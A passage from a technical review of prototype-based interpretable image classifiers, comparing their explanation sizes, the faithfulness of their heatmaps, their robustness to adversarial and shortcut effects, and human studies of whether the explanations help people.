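The global size matters most to someone auditing the whole model. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for skin lesions that had learned a prototype for coloured patches, which appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. An auditor looking for such shortcuts has to check every prototype. The local size matters more to someone who only wants to know why the classifier labelled one photograph a wren, because they can skip the prototypes that played no part. Sparsity affects both tasks, because each non-zero weight links a prototype to a class, and somebody may have to read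 that link.

The number of non-zero weights in the final layer is a better guide to how much a person must read than sparsity, the percentage of weights that are zero. A sparsity above 99% may only mean that there are many classes. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, the final layer has 400,000 weights. If every prototype counted only for its own class, 2,000 weights would be non-zero and the sparsity would be 99.5%. With 100 prototypes and ten classes, the same arrangement would have 100 non-zero weights and a sparsity of 90%.

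### One encoder, four datasets

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* gives the most direct comparison of sizes. For it, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller retrained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same encoder, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing, trained each model four times on the rest using four-fold cross-validation, and averaged the results.

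The table covers three of the datasets. In the third, the classifier has to mark which of 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, an animal has.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Global size | Local size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| Birds (200 species) | ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| Birds (200 species) | PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |
| Cars (196 models) | ProtoPNet | 82.6% | 1,960 | 1,198 |
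| Cars (196 models) | ProtoPool | 83.3% | 201 | 170 |
| Cars (196 models) | PIP-Net | 85.8% | 514 | 69 |
| Animal attributes (49) | ProtoPNet | 43.9% | 490 | 184 |
| Animal attributes (49) | ProtoPool | 46.3% | 168 | 88 |
| Animal attributes (49) | PIP-Net | 62.4% | 206 | 70 |

The attribute accuracies are low, presumably because an image counts as correct only if all 49 labels are right. The F1 scores for attributes are all above 91%.

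The fourth dataset has ten classes of animals, with different backgrounds in the training and test images. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool had 50 prototypes each and scored about 90%, with local sizes of about 16 and 3. PIP-Net scored 91.4% with a local size of 71. A ProtoPNet user would therefore have about 16 active prototypes to read with ten classes, but 1,348 with 200 species. PIP-Net's local size hardly changed, so it has the most active prototypes to read of any model on this dataset and the fewest on the other three.

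PIP-Net was also the most accurate model on all four datasets, so a short explanation did not mean lower accuracy here. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes. The accuracies on birds and cars are also 5 to 10 points below those in the original papers. Schlinge and colleagues had expected lower accuracy, and wanted to know whether the models would stay interpretable under less favourable conditions. They attribute the drop for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool mainly to using prototypes half as long as before, and the drop for PIP-Net to dividing images into 7 × 7 patches instead of 28 × 28. They also trained on only about half of each dataset and held out the rest for validation and testing.

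The number of non-zero weights affects how much a person must read. On the attribute dataset, only 18% of ProtoPNet's weights were zero, which left about 19,600 non-zero links between 490 prototypes and 49 attributes, or 400 per attribute. On birds, it had four times as many prototypes but only about 2,800 links, or 14 per species.

### Removing prototypes

Chen and colleagues proposed pruning ProtoPNet after training to remove prototypes that seem to show background. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this on birds, pruning removed 108 of the 2,000 prototypes and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. Accuracy also fell on cars, from 82.6% to 81.8%, but rose slightly on the ten animal classes.

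Accuracy fell when the prototypes were removed, which suggests that they affected the model's decisions. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet's decisions depend on a delicate interaction among many prototypes, including some that don't clearly belong to any class. If so, a user who ignores a prototype because it shows only leaves or sky would miss part of the reason for the decision. This is plausible, but the falls in accuracy are weak evidence for it because they are no larger than the typical variation between runs.

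Pruning may even have made the model take longer to audit. Going by the reported sparsities, the number of non-zero weights rose from about 2,800 to 3,400 on birds and from 2,500 to 4,300 on cars. Removing prototypes can't add non-zero weights, so retraining the final layer probably added them to the remaining prototypes to make up for the ones removed. These figures also vary a lot between runs.

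Limiting ProtoQuant to ten prototypes per bird species reduced its accuracy only slightly after retraining, and Janusz and colleagues also tried much stricter limits. The full model scored 87.8%.

| Prototypes allowed per species | Accuracy without retraining | Accuracy after retraining | Different prototypes left after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.2% | 86.1% | 1,498 |
| 8 | 62.7% | 84.8% | 1,260 |
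| 5 | 56.1% | 78.2% | 786 |
| 1 | 31.3% | 42.0% | 182 |

Even after retraining, limiting the model to five prototypes per species lowers accuracy by almost 10 points, and an auditor would still have 786 prototypes to look at.

### What counts as active?

Published local sizes for ProtoPNet on the bird photographs range from 10 to 2,000. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, list 10, the number of prototypes belonging to the predicted species. Nauta and colleagues list 2,000 because ProtoPNet calculates a similarity for every prototype. Schlinge and colleagues list 1,348, counting a prototype as active if its similarity is more than 10% of the highest similarity in the image.

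Suppose five prototypes have similarities of 5.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If the threshold is 10% of the highest similarity, it is 0.5, and three prototypes are active. If the highest similarity were 2.5 and the other four were unchanged, the threshold would be 0.25 and all five would be active. With a 20% threshold, two would be active in the first case and three in the second.

ProtoPNet's similarity formula also makes it easy to pass the threshold. If the best match has a squared distance of 0.1, its similarity is 2.40 and the threshold is 0.24. Any prototype within a squared distance of about 3.7 then counts as active, which is about 37 times the squared distance of the best match.

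For PIP-Net, Nauta and colleagues counted only prototypes with a similarity above 0.1 and a non-zero weight. With a ResNet-50, they found 12 per bird photograph, 5 of which counted towards the predicted species. Schlinge and colleagues' formula does not require a non-zero weight, which probably explains much of the difference between 12 and 68. This may also explain why their count stays near 70 on every dataset. PIP-Net assigns each of the 49 patches to one or a few prototypes, so the number of prototypes it finds should depend more on the number of patches than on the number of classes.

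Neither threshold measures a prototype's effect on the decision. A prototype with a similarity of 0.09 and a weight of 20 falls below Nauta and colleagues' threshold but adds 1.8 to a class's score, while one with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 passes the threshold but adds only 0.05.

How many terms a person must read depends on what they want to check. In Schlinge and colleagues' ProtoPNet, recomputing the score for one bird species takes about 14 terms, and comparing it with one rival takes about 28. Confirming that no other species scores higher takes all 2,800.

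### How the list grows with the number of classes

If each class has a fixed number of prototypes, the total grows in proportion to the number of classes. At ten seconds each, a person would need five and a half hours to look through ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes, and 28 hours to look through the 10,000 prototypes for 1,000 classes. The number of entries in fuzzy fingerprints also grows in proportion to the number of classes, with k entries per class. A full grid of fuzzy rules grows with the number of features instead, and this growth is much faster.

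Explaining what each prototype responds to gives a person more to read. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) scores how much each of five visual characteristics, such as hue and shape, matters to a match. With 2,000 prototypes, there are 10,000 scores for every photograph. The paper therefore also averages each prototype's scores over the training images, and an auditor can read these averages once, before the classifier processes any new photographs.

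A decision tree reduces the reading needed to check a single decision far more than the reading needed to audit the whole model. If every class has its own end point, a tree with two branches at each branching point needs at least N − 1 branching points for N classes. ProtoTree has one prototype at each branching point. It uses 195 for 196 car models, which is the minimum, and 202 for 200 bird species, which is three more than the minimum. A tree for 1,000 classes would need at least 999 prototypes. But checking one decision only requires following one path, which in a balanced tree passes about 8 branching points with 200 classes and 10 with 1,000.

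Sharing prototypes between classes can slow the growth of the list. With a ConvNeXt encoder, PIP-Net used 172 prototypes for 37 cat and dog breeds (4.6 per class) and 495 for 200 bird species (2.5 per class). On 158 ImageNet classes it used only 262, but its accuracy was 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

Turbé and colleagues' own classifier, ProtoFM, uses even fewer prototypes, with 74 for the 200 bird species and about six active per photograph. It uses the frozen encoder DINOv2 and has an accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary output layer on the same encoder.

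However, sharing prototypes doesn't guarantee a short list on the full ImageNet. ProtoQuant's usual ratio of ten prototypes per class would give 10,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as many as ProtoPNet would need without sharing. Janusz and colleagues tested ProtoQuant on birds, and their results suggest so many may be unnecessary. It scored 86.0% with 500 prototypes, 87.7% with 4,000 and 87.4% with 128,000.

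DisParQ manages with a list of 1,024 parts on ImageNet, though a person can't recompute its decisions by hand.

A short list of prototypes is easier to take in, but it can also make each prototype's meaning less specific. Elhadri and colleagues describe this trade-off as an unsolved problem. Nauta and colleagues illustrate it with drawings in which children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A classifier trained to use few prototypes could learn a single one for both, and nobody shown a picture of the sun would guess that the prototype also stands for the dog.

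Schlinge and colleagues' results for ProtoPool on birds suggest a similar problem. On average, 168 of its 205 prototypes were active in each photograph. A prototype that is active in most bird photographs can hardly represent a specific feature such as a red throat, although a stricter threshold for counting prototypes as active would make them look more selective.

Nauta and colleagues also measured how often the ten patches that best matched a prototype showed the same part of a bird. The average was 46% for ProtoPNet, 36% for ProtoPool and 14% for ProtoTree, so the models with fewer prototypes had less consistent ones. PIP-Net was an exception, with 93%. But when Janusz and colleagues tested PIP-Net with a coarser grid of patches and most of the encoder frozen, it reached 34%.

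### Showing only the best matches

Most displays show a user only the few best matches, but the classifier adds up all the matches. Turbé and colleagues note that the usual display has three or four prototypes, which often account for less than half of the predicted class's score. In an extreme case, an average of 504 prototypes contributed to ProtoViT's predictions on a dataset of artificial birds.

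Turbé and colleagues propose printing the share of the score that the displayed prototypes explain. Each prototype contributes its similarity multiplied by its weight for the class, so

coverage = contributions of the displayed prototypes / total score of the predicted class

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) give an example suited to this calculation in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. A classifier with five prototypes must decide whether a photograph shows a royal penguin or an emperor penguin.

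| Prototype | Similarity | Adds to "royal" | Adds to "emperor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal beak | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Emperor beak | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | | 115 | 47 |

A display that shows only the royal beak covers 80/115, or 70%, of the winning score. Adding the crests raises the coverage to 96%, but the user still wouldn't know that the classifier had also found something like an emperor's neck patch, which is most of the evidence for the runner-up. A display should therefore also give the coverage for the runner-up, which here would be 0% until the neck patch is shown and 64% afterward.

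Negative weights can push coverage above 100%. If the displayed prototypes add 6 points and the hidden ones add 4 and subtract 5, the total is 5 and the coverage is 6/5, or 120%. Ignoring the minus signs gives 6/15, or 40%, which better describes how much the user can see. ProtoFM and PIP-Net don't have this problem because their weights are never negative.

High coverage doesn't prove that the displayed matches determine the decision. Soria and colleagues test whether they do by assuming the worst case for the hidden prototypes. If a display shows only the royal beak, with a similarity of 8, any other prototype could have a similarity of up to 8. A photograph with the same royal beak score, but with 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch, would score 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the same explanation would fit the opposite decision.

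If the display also shows the neck patch, with a similarity of 3, no hidden prototype can have a similarity above 3. In the worst case, "emperor" gets 81 points and "royal" gets 95, so the two matches guarantee the answer. The display still covers only 70% of the winning score, because the neck patch adds nothing to it.

Soria and colleagues counted how many of ProtoPNet's best matches must be listed to give such a guarantee. The average was 25 for cars, 239 for birds and 897 for CIFAR-100, where the model started with 1,000 prototypes. Listing ten was usually not enough. Wrong predictions needed longer lists than correct ones (352 matches versus 217 for birds, and 141 versus 12 for cars), so an unusually long list could be a sign that the prediction is wrong.

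These counts are probably higher than a person needs, because the worst case assumes that all the hidden prototypes favour a rival class as strongly as possible at once, which may not happen for any real photograph.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), compared several designs on the birds. ProtoPNet needed an average of 314 prototypes per photograph, ProtoPool 67 and PIP-Net 18, at accuracies between 82.5% and 83.9%. The numbers vary greatly between photographs, with a standard deviation of 38 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's lists are short largely because most of its weights are zero and none are negative. A hidden prototype with zero weight for two classes can't change which of them scores higher, and one with a positive weight can't lower a class's score.

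Developers can also train a classifier to rely on fewer prototypes, which shortens the calculation as well as the display. Turbé and colleagues do this in ProtoFM with a penalty based on

(Σ|r|)² / Σr²

where the r are the prototypes' contributions to the class scores. Four equal contributions give a value of 4, while a single contribution gives 1, so the penalty favours a few large contributions over many small ones. On the artificial birds, ProtoFM used six prototypes per prediction with this penalty and nine without it. Its accuracy was 95.8% with the penalty and 94.6% without, so the shorter explanations didn't make it less accurate.

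## Do the explanations match what the model does?

The matching step of a prototype classifier is exact, since anyone who has the embedding and the prototypes can recompute it. The pictures and lists that present this step to users are less reliable. In tests on image classifiers, heatmaps often marked the wrong part of a photograph, and one bird classifier stayed nearly as accurate when pictures of car parts replaced its prototypes. Better heatmaps did not reduce accuracy, and several changes to training reduced it little or not at all. But training a model to resist deliberate tampering lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

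### What does unit 588 respond to?

A user can recompute a fuzzy fingerprint's scores by hand, but the fingerprint doesn't explain why the encoder activated a particular unit. Unit 588, for example, is in the seven-unit fingerprints for five of DailyDialog's seven classes, covering every emotion except anger. It might respond to emotion in general and rank eighth for anger, just below the cut-off, but it could also respond to exclamation marks or to several unrelated things.

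To give the unit a meaning, a researcher could read the lines that activate it most, write a description and test whether the description predicts the unit's activation on new lines. Dugan and colleagues test their autoencoder features this way. Editing lines would be a stricter test. If adding an exclamation mark to "The shop opens at nine" activates the unit as strongly as "I'm terrified" does, "emotion" is probably the wrong description. Setting the unit to zero and classifying the lines again would show whether the unit affects the decisions. Pereira and colleagues don't report any of these tests.

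Even a perfect description of unit 588 would explain very little. The best result on DailyDialog needed 300 units, so each unit adds at most 1/300, or about 0.003, to a class's score. "Whatever you say!" scores 0.38 for anger, so each unit accounts for less than 1% of that. A user would need descriptions of hundreds of units to understand the score.

### Would retraining give the same fingerprints?

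Pereira and colleagues don't compare the fingerprints from their five training runs, so unit 588 might matter in some runs but not others.

Differences between runs are to be expected because an output layer computes w · z, which stays the same if two units swap places in both the weights w and the embedding z. Little in training therefore favors unit 588 over unit 12 for a particular role. All five runs start from the same pretrained RoBERTa, which probably keeps many units in similar roles. But each run starts with a new output layer, whose random weights influence which units become active for which class.

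Two runs may not be comparable even after their units are renumbered to match. If one run's embeddings are a rotated version of the other's, and the output layer's weights are rotated the same way, both runs give the same scores. But a 45-degree rotation turns the embedding (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), so one dominant unit becomes two equal ones and the ranking of units changes. Rotation doesn't change the distances between class averages, so nearest-mean classifiers are easier to compare across runs.

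A researcher could first count how many units two runs' fingerprints for the same class share, and compare that with the roughly 117 that two random sets of 300 would share. They could then run the same lines through both encoders, pair the units whose activations rise and fall together, and count the overlap again using those pairs. If the overlap stayed low, any description of unit 588 would apply to only one trained model, and a developer would have to write new descriptions after every retraining.

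### Heatmaps that point to the wrong place

Part-prototype models have an advantage over fingerprints because they can show a picture of each match. But the standard heatmaps in ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are enlarged similarity maps, so they can miss pixels that affected a match.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested these heatmaps by hiding the pixels each one marked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and measuring how much of the similarity remained. They compared the standard heatmaps with those from two methods that trace the similarity back through the encoder. Smoothgrads measures how strongly each pixel affects the similarity, averaged over noisy copies of the image. PRP passes the similarity back one layer at a time and divides it among each layer's inputs.

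For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, hiding the pixels marked by the standard heatmap left 98% of the similarity on average, so those pixels hardly mattered. Hiding the pixels marked by PRP left 77%. The gap was smaller for ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, where 39% remained with the standard heatmap and 31% with PRP, probably because its photographs were cropped and almost any marked area would include some of the bird.

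In the standard heatmaps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes appeared to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the marked pixels were on the bird. With PRP, only one prototype (0.5%) did. The standard heatmaps therefore misrepresented what the prototypes matched and made the model look worse than it was. For a ProtoPNet with a VGG19 encoder, however, even PRP placed 10% of the prototypes on the background.

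Replacing the heatmap doesn't change the model, so it takes computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy. The same is true of Shapley values, which divide a score among parts of the input by averaging each part's effect over every order of adding them. Suppose a match has a similarity of 4 with only the bird's head visible, 1 with only a branch, 6 with both and 0 with neither. The head adds 4 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is 4.5, and the branch's is 1.5. The shares always add up to the full similarity. But an image with 49 patches has more than 500 trillion possible combinations, so in practice the values have to be estimated. They also depend on what replaces a hidden patch, such as grey or a blur.

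### Pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether pixels outside the box affect a prototype's similarity score. In each bird photograph, they drew the usual box around the match for the best-matching prototype, then used an algorithm to change only the pixels outside the box in the way that would lower the similarity most. If the box contained everything that mattered, the similarity would stay the same.

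When an algorithm altered the image outside the box that marks a match, the strength of the match in ProtoPNet fell by 23.7% on average, and the model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The box therefore doesn't show everything that affects the match, and the match is unstable. However, the algorithm looked for the most damaging changes, so the test doesn't measure how much the surroundings affect matches in ordinary photographs.

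Sacha and colleagues tried two remedies. The first runs each training image through the model a second time with everything outside the box blacked out, and adds an alignment loss that penalises differences between the two similarity maps. The second hides random rectangles in half of the training images. The table shows the best combination for each model, all with a ResNet-34 encoder. TesNet is a relative of ProtoPNet with a different similarity formula.

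| Model | Fall in similarity, original → improved | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% → 1.7% | 76.4% → 76.5% | 68.2% → 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% → 8.4% | 80.8% → 81.2% | 76.0% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% → 1.7% | 82.5% → 82.9% | 70.4% → 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% → 0.1% | 81.6% → 82.6% | 75.8% → 81.5% |

None of the four models lost accuracy, though stronger settings can reduce it. ProtoTree's accuracy fell to 72.4% with the alignment loss at its highest weight. The alignment loss also makes training about 40% slower. Hiding rectangles adds almost no computation and produced most of the improvement in ProtoPNet, where it reduced the fall in similarity to 5.0% on its own and raised accuracy to 78.6%.

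### Moving a match from head to stomach

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) chose a prototype that matched a sensible part of an image, such as a bird's head, and searched for pixel changes that would lower the similarity there and raise it elsewhere. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people can hardly see.

In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had originally matched the head, although the model still named the right species. The match was unstable, and it relied on a similarity that people would not recognise, since the stomach still looks like a stomach.

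Hoffmann and colleagues systematically tested 200 correctly classified photographs by trying to move each of the five best matches. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. This measure is generous because moving one match in five counts as a success. An attacker would also need full access to the model.

Random noise can also change where prototypes match an image. When Huang and colleagues added noise to bird photographs, ProtoPNet's prototypes stayed on the same body parts only 54% to 60% of the time, depending on the encoder. The test is strict, because the box around a match can contain several labelled parts and losing any one of them counts as a change.

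The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data. It reduced the success rate of Hoffmann and colleagues' attack to 34.0% and 27.0%. But it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

For classifiers that choose the nearest prototype, simple geometry gives a guarantee without any retraining. Let d_A be the distance from the embedding to the nearest prototype of the predicted class, and d_B the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If the embedding moves by r, neither distance can change by more than r. The class therefore can't change as long as

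r < (d_B − d_A)/2

In the earlier example with class averages at (1, 1) and (3, 2), the input (2, 1) is 1 away from the first average and 1.41 away from the second, so moving it by less than 0.2 in any direction cannot change its predicted class.

This certificate covers only changes to the embedding. If the encoder can magnify a change in the pixels 100 times, the safe change to the image is just 0.002. Developers can train encoders that magnify changes less, but this usually lowers accuracy. The certificate also applies only to the predicted class. In Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, the class stayed correct while the explanation stopped making sense.

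### An invisible shortcut

Hoffmann and colleagues' second experiment involved no attacker. They applied strong JPEG compression, which people barely notice, to all the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species. Such a difference between species could arise by accident if the images came from two sources. They tested the model on images with the same pattern of compression and on the original images. The table also shows results for an ordinary ProtoPNet and for one whose training images were randomly compressed half of the time, regardless of species.

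| Encoder | Ordinary training, original images | Half the species compressed, same pattern in test | Half the species compressed, original images | Random compression, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The second column is higher than the first because compression reveals which half of the species a bird belongs to. Without this clue, the model probably got most of the compressed species wrong.

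The explanations did not show this. They placed a bird's head next to a similar head. When the compression was removed, the similarity the model computed dropped sharply, although the two versions of the photograph looked alike to people. The model was using a similarity that people would not recognise, and a better heatmap wouldn't reveal that because the heatmap could already be marking the right place.

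Random compression during training removed most of the problem, though the similarities still varied somewhat. It lowered accuracy by 1.9 points with ResNet-34 and by almost nothing with the other two encoders.

### Recognising birds by car parts

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT, the transformer version described earlier, on birds as usual. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs and retrained the final layer. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of bird species the model had never seen.

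| Encoder | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Car parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

The model lost only 1.5 and 2.5 points with the two better encoders. In one explanation, the eye of a least auklet, a small seabird, matched a headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches, such as blue feathers with blue paintwork, seemed to depend on colour.

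Some algebra suggests why this works. Suppose each similarity is a dot product p_k · z between a prototype and the same embedding. The score of a class is then

Σ w_k (p_k · z) = (Σ w_k p_k) · z

which is an ordinary output layer with the weights Σ w_k p_k. Different prototypes can give the same weights. With the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights 2 and 1 give the score 2z₁ + z₂. With (1, 1) and (1, −1), the weights 1.5 and 0.5 give exactly the same score. ProtoViT is more complicated because each prototype picks its own patches, but with 2,000 prototypes the final layer has a great deal of freedom to compensate for odd ones.

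High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes mean anything. But the experiment doesn't show that ProtoViT's original prototypes are meaningless, because Baniecki and Biecek chose the car parts for their closeness to those prototypes. Anyone who looked at the pictures would notice the cars, although prototypes from other bird species would be much harder to spot.

The swap doesn't work on PIP-Net, which has no projection step. But Baniecki and Biecek trained a PIP-Net to change its answer when a small mark appeared in a medical image, while its explanation hardly changed. They also failed to reproduce PIP-Net's ability to leave unfamiliar images unclassified. Their models for skin lesions and bone X-rays accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

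### Does a prototype always stand for the same thing?

Chen and colleagues wrote that the patches closest to a ProtoPNet prototype generally show the same thing, such as the head of a black-footed albatross. Huang and colleagues checked this on all test images of each prototype's species. They called a prototype consistent if its match included the same body part in at least 80% of the images. Only 15% to 32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, depending on the encoder.

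Both findings could be right, because Chen and colleagues looked only at the closest patches, while Huang and colleagues also counted photographs where the match was weak or the part was hidden. Huang and colleagues also located the matches with enlarged similarity maps, which Xu-Darme and colleagues found unreliable, so some of the inconsistency may come from the measurement.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is another alignment loss. An encoder's early layers retain spatial information better than its late layers, so the loss trains the late layers to preserve the early layers' pattern of similarities between image locations. Adding this loss to their improved ProtoPNet raised the share of consistent prototypes by 2 to 6 points, to between 57% and 72%, and accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

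Even a consistent prototype can be hard to describe, since a match on the head might depend on its colour or its shape. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma and colleagues show several examples of each prototype. They represent each prototype as a ball instead of a point and give every patch inside the ball the same similarity, so each training patch in it illustrates the prototype equally well. They report accuracy similar to that of the original models.

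*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* describes in words why an image matches a prototype. The method changes one characteristic of a photograph, such as its hue, and measures how much the similarity falls. If the similarity falls from 6.0 to 5.8 when the hue changes and to 3.1 when the texture is smoothed, hue scores 0.2 and texture 2.9. One prototype from a spotted catbird seemed to represent something green, but the scores showed that its dotted pattern mattered and its hue did not.

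These scores are computed after the model is trained, so they don't affect its accuracy. But they cover only five characteristics, and a user who learns that texture matters still doesn't know which texture. The scores also wouldn't reveal a shortcut such as JPEG compression unless someone thought to test for it.

### Finding and removing shortcuts

Visible prototypes have helped people find shortcuts, such as the coloured patches in photographs of benign skin lesions. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a tool for removing these shortcuts, which shows a person each prototype with the images that match it best. If the matching part of an image seems wrong, such as a patch of background, the person clicks on it, and the tool stores a cut-out of that part and retrains the model to stop matching it. One click can replace corrections to many individual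 images, because a prototype may respond to the same shortcut in all of them.

This works because a shortcut can affect a ProtoPNet's decision only through its prototypes, which a developer can check. Neither an ordinary output layer nor an embedding fingerprint has a similar list to check. A developer could delete unit 588 from every fingerprint but wouldn't know whether this removed a shortcut or useful evidence.

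The person's corrections are limited by how accurately the pictures show what each prototype detects. Someone checking ProtoTree with its standard heatmaps might reject about 70 of its roughly 200 prototypes as background, although PRP suggests that only one is. Elhadri and colleagues add that prototypes with several meanings are hard to judge, since removing one could also remove something useful. With the compressed photographs, a person would see only well-matched bird heads and have no reason to reject any prototype.

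## Do people understand and decide better with these models?

People who see a prototype model's ten best matches can usually work out which class it chose, but they are much worse at judging whether the choice is right. In one trial, clinicians' accuracy in classifying brain recordings rose from 47% to 71% when they used a prototype model. However, they saw the model's answer as well as a prototype, so the trial can't show how much the prototype itself helped.

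### Why a good match can mislead

Researchers have given people four tasks with prototype models: rating how good a match looks, judging whether a prediction is right, working out what the model predicted, and making a decision with the model's help. Doing well at one of these tasks is weak evidence of doing well at the others.

Suppose a model mistakes a wren for a sparrow and shows a stored sparrow wing that does look like the wren's. Participants who rate the match as good are correct, and so are those who work out that the model chose "sparrow". But those who conclude that the bird is a sparrow are wrong, and a more convincing match makes that mistake more likely. In a study that only collects ratings, this explanation would count as a success.

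### Do the matches look alike to people?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested six part-prototype models with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The models classified birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives.

In one experiment, participants saw prototypes from two models and chose the one that marked a relevant part of the animal or car. In another, they saw two matches, each pairing a prototype with the part of a new photograph it had matched, and chose the one whose parts were more alike. They could also answer "both" or "none". The table shows how often participants accepted each model's prototypes and matches. The last column comes from a third experiment, in which they had to work out the model's prediction.

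| Model | Prototype accepted | Match accepted | Prediction worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Participants accepted about 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes but only 35% of its matches. So a prototype can show a clear wing or beak, and the model can still match it to something that looks quite different to people. Participants accepted fewer than half of each model's matches.

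Some of the low ratings may be due to the display. Davoodi and colleagues outlined the most active area of each heatmap, but Xu-Darme and colleagues found that heatmaps can mark the wrong place. Participants also first had to give the expected answer on seven practice pairs, which may have excluded people who judged similarity differently from the researchers.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared people's similarity ratings with the models' own. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, which is almost none, and −0.25 and −0.52 in two experiments with ProtoPNet. The ProtoPNet correlations are presumably negative because the researchers used ranks, with 1 as the best match, so −1 would mean perfect agreement.

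The evidence that the model's measure of similarity differs from people's is much weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues infer a mismatch for ProtoPNet because neither correlation is statistically significant. But the p-values they report, 0.49 and 0.12, fit a test on just ten data points, where even a correlation of −0.6 would not be significant.

Medical students were more positive about matches between heart traces. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that learns prototypes from unlabelled traces and only then assigns them to diagnoses. Seven final-year students rated explanations from this model and from one that learned its prototypes from labelled traces, for 20 cases covering four diagnoses. They found 83% of ProtoSSL's matches convincing and rated 91% of its prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 68% and 66% for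 the other model.

The p-value for both differences is 0.0156, the lowest this test can give with seven people, so every student rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions. However, ProtoSSL was slightly less accurate than the other model on the full dataset, with an average AUC of 0.88 against 0.90. People may therefore prefer the explanations of a less accurate model.

Both models had diagnosed all 20 cases correctly, so the students never saw a convincing match for a wrong diagnosis. The study therefore can't show whether these explanations would help a doctor catch a model's mistake. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding an explanation acceptable is different from finding it clinically useful.

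### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

Kim and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, with 50 Mechanical Turk participants in each experiment. They hid the species names so participants had to rely on the explanations. In the first experiment, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right.

| Model | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
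|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With ProtoTree, participants accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones, and their overall score was not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly, so misunderstanding decision trees was probably not the cause.

ProtoPNet's explanations helped a little. If a classifier is right on 80 of 100 photographs and a user accepts predictions at the rates in the table, the user accepts about 59 correct predictions and 11 wrong ones. That makes 85% of the accepted predictions right, compared with 80% of all predictions. But the user also rejects about 31 predictions, including 21 correct ones.

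In the second experiment, participants saw four possible classes for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct class. They were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. With GradCAM, which draws a heatmap for an ordinary network, they were right 71.2% of the time, so heatmaps helped more than prototypes here.

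All of these scores come from photographs that the models classified correctly. When Kim and colleagues used photographs that the ordinary network had misclassified, the score with GradCAM fell to 26.4%, about the same as guessing. They didn't run this test with the prototype models.

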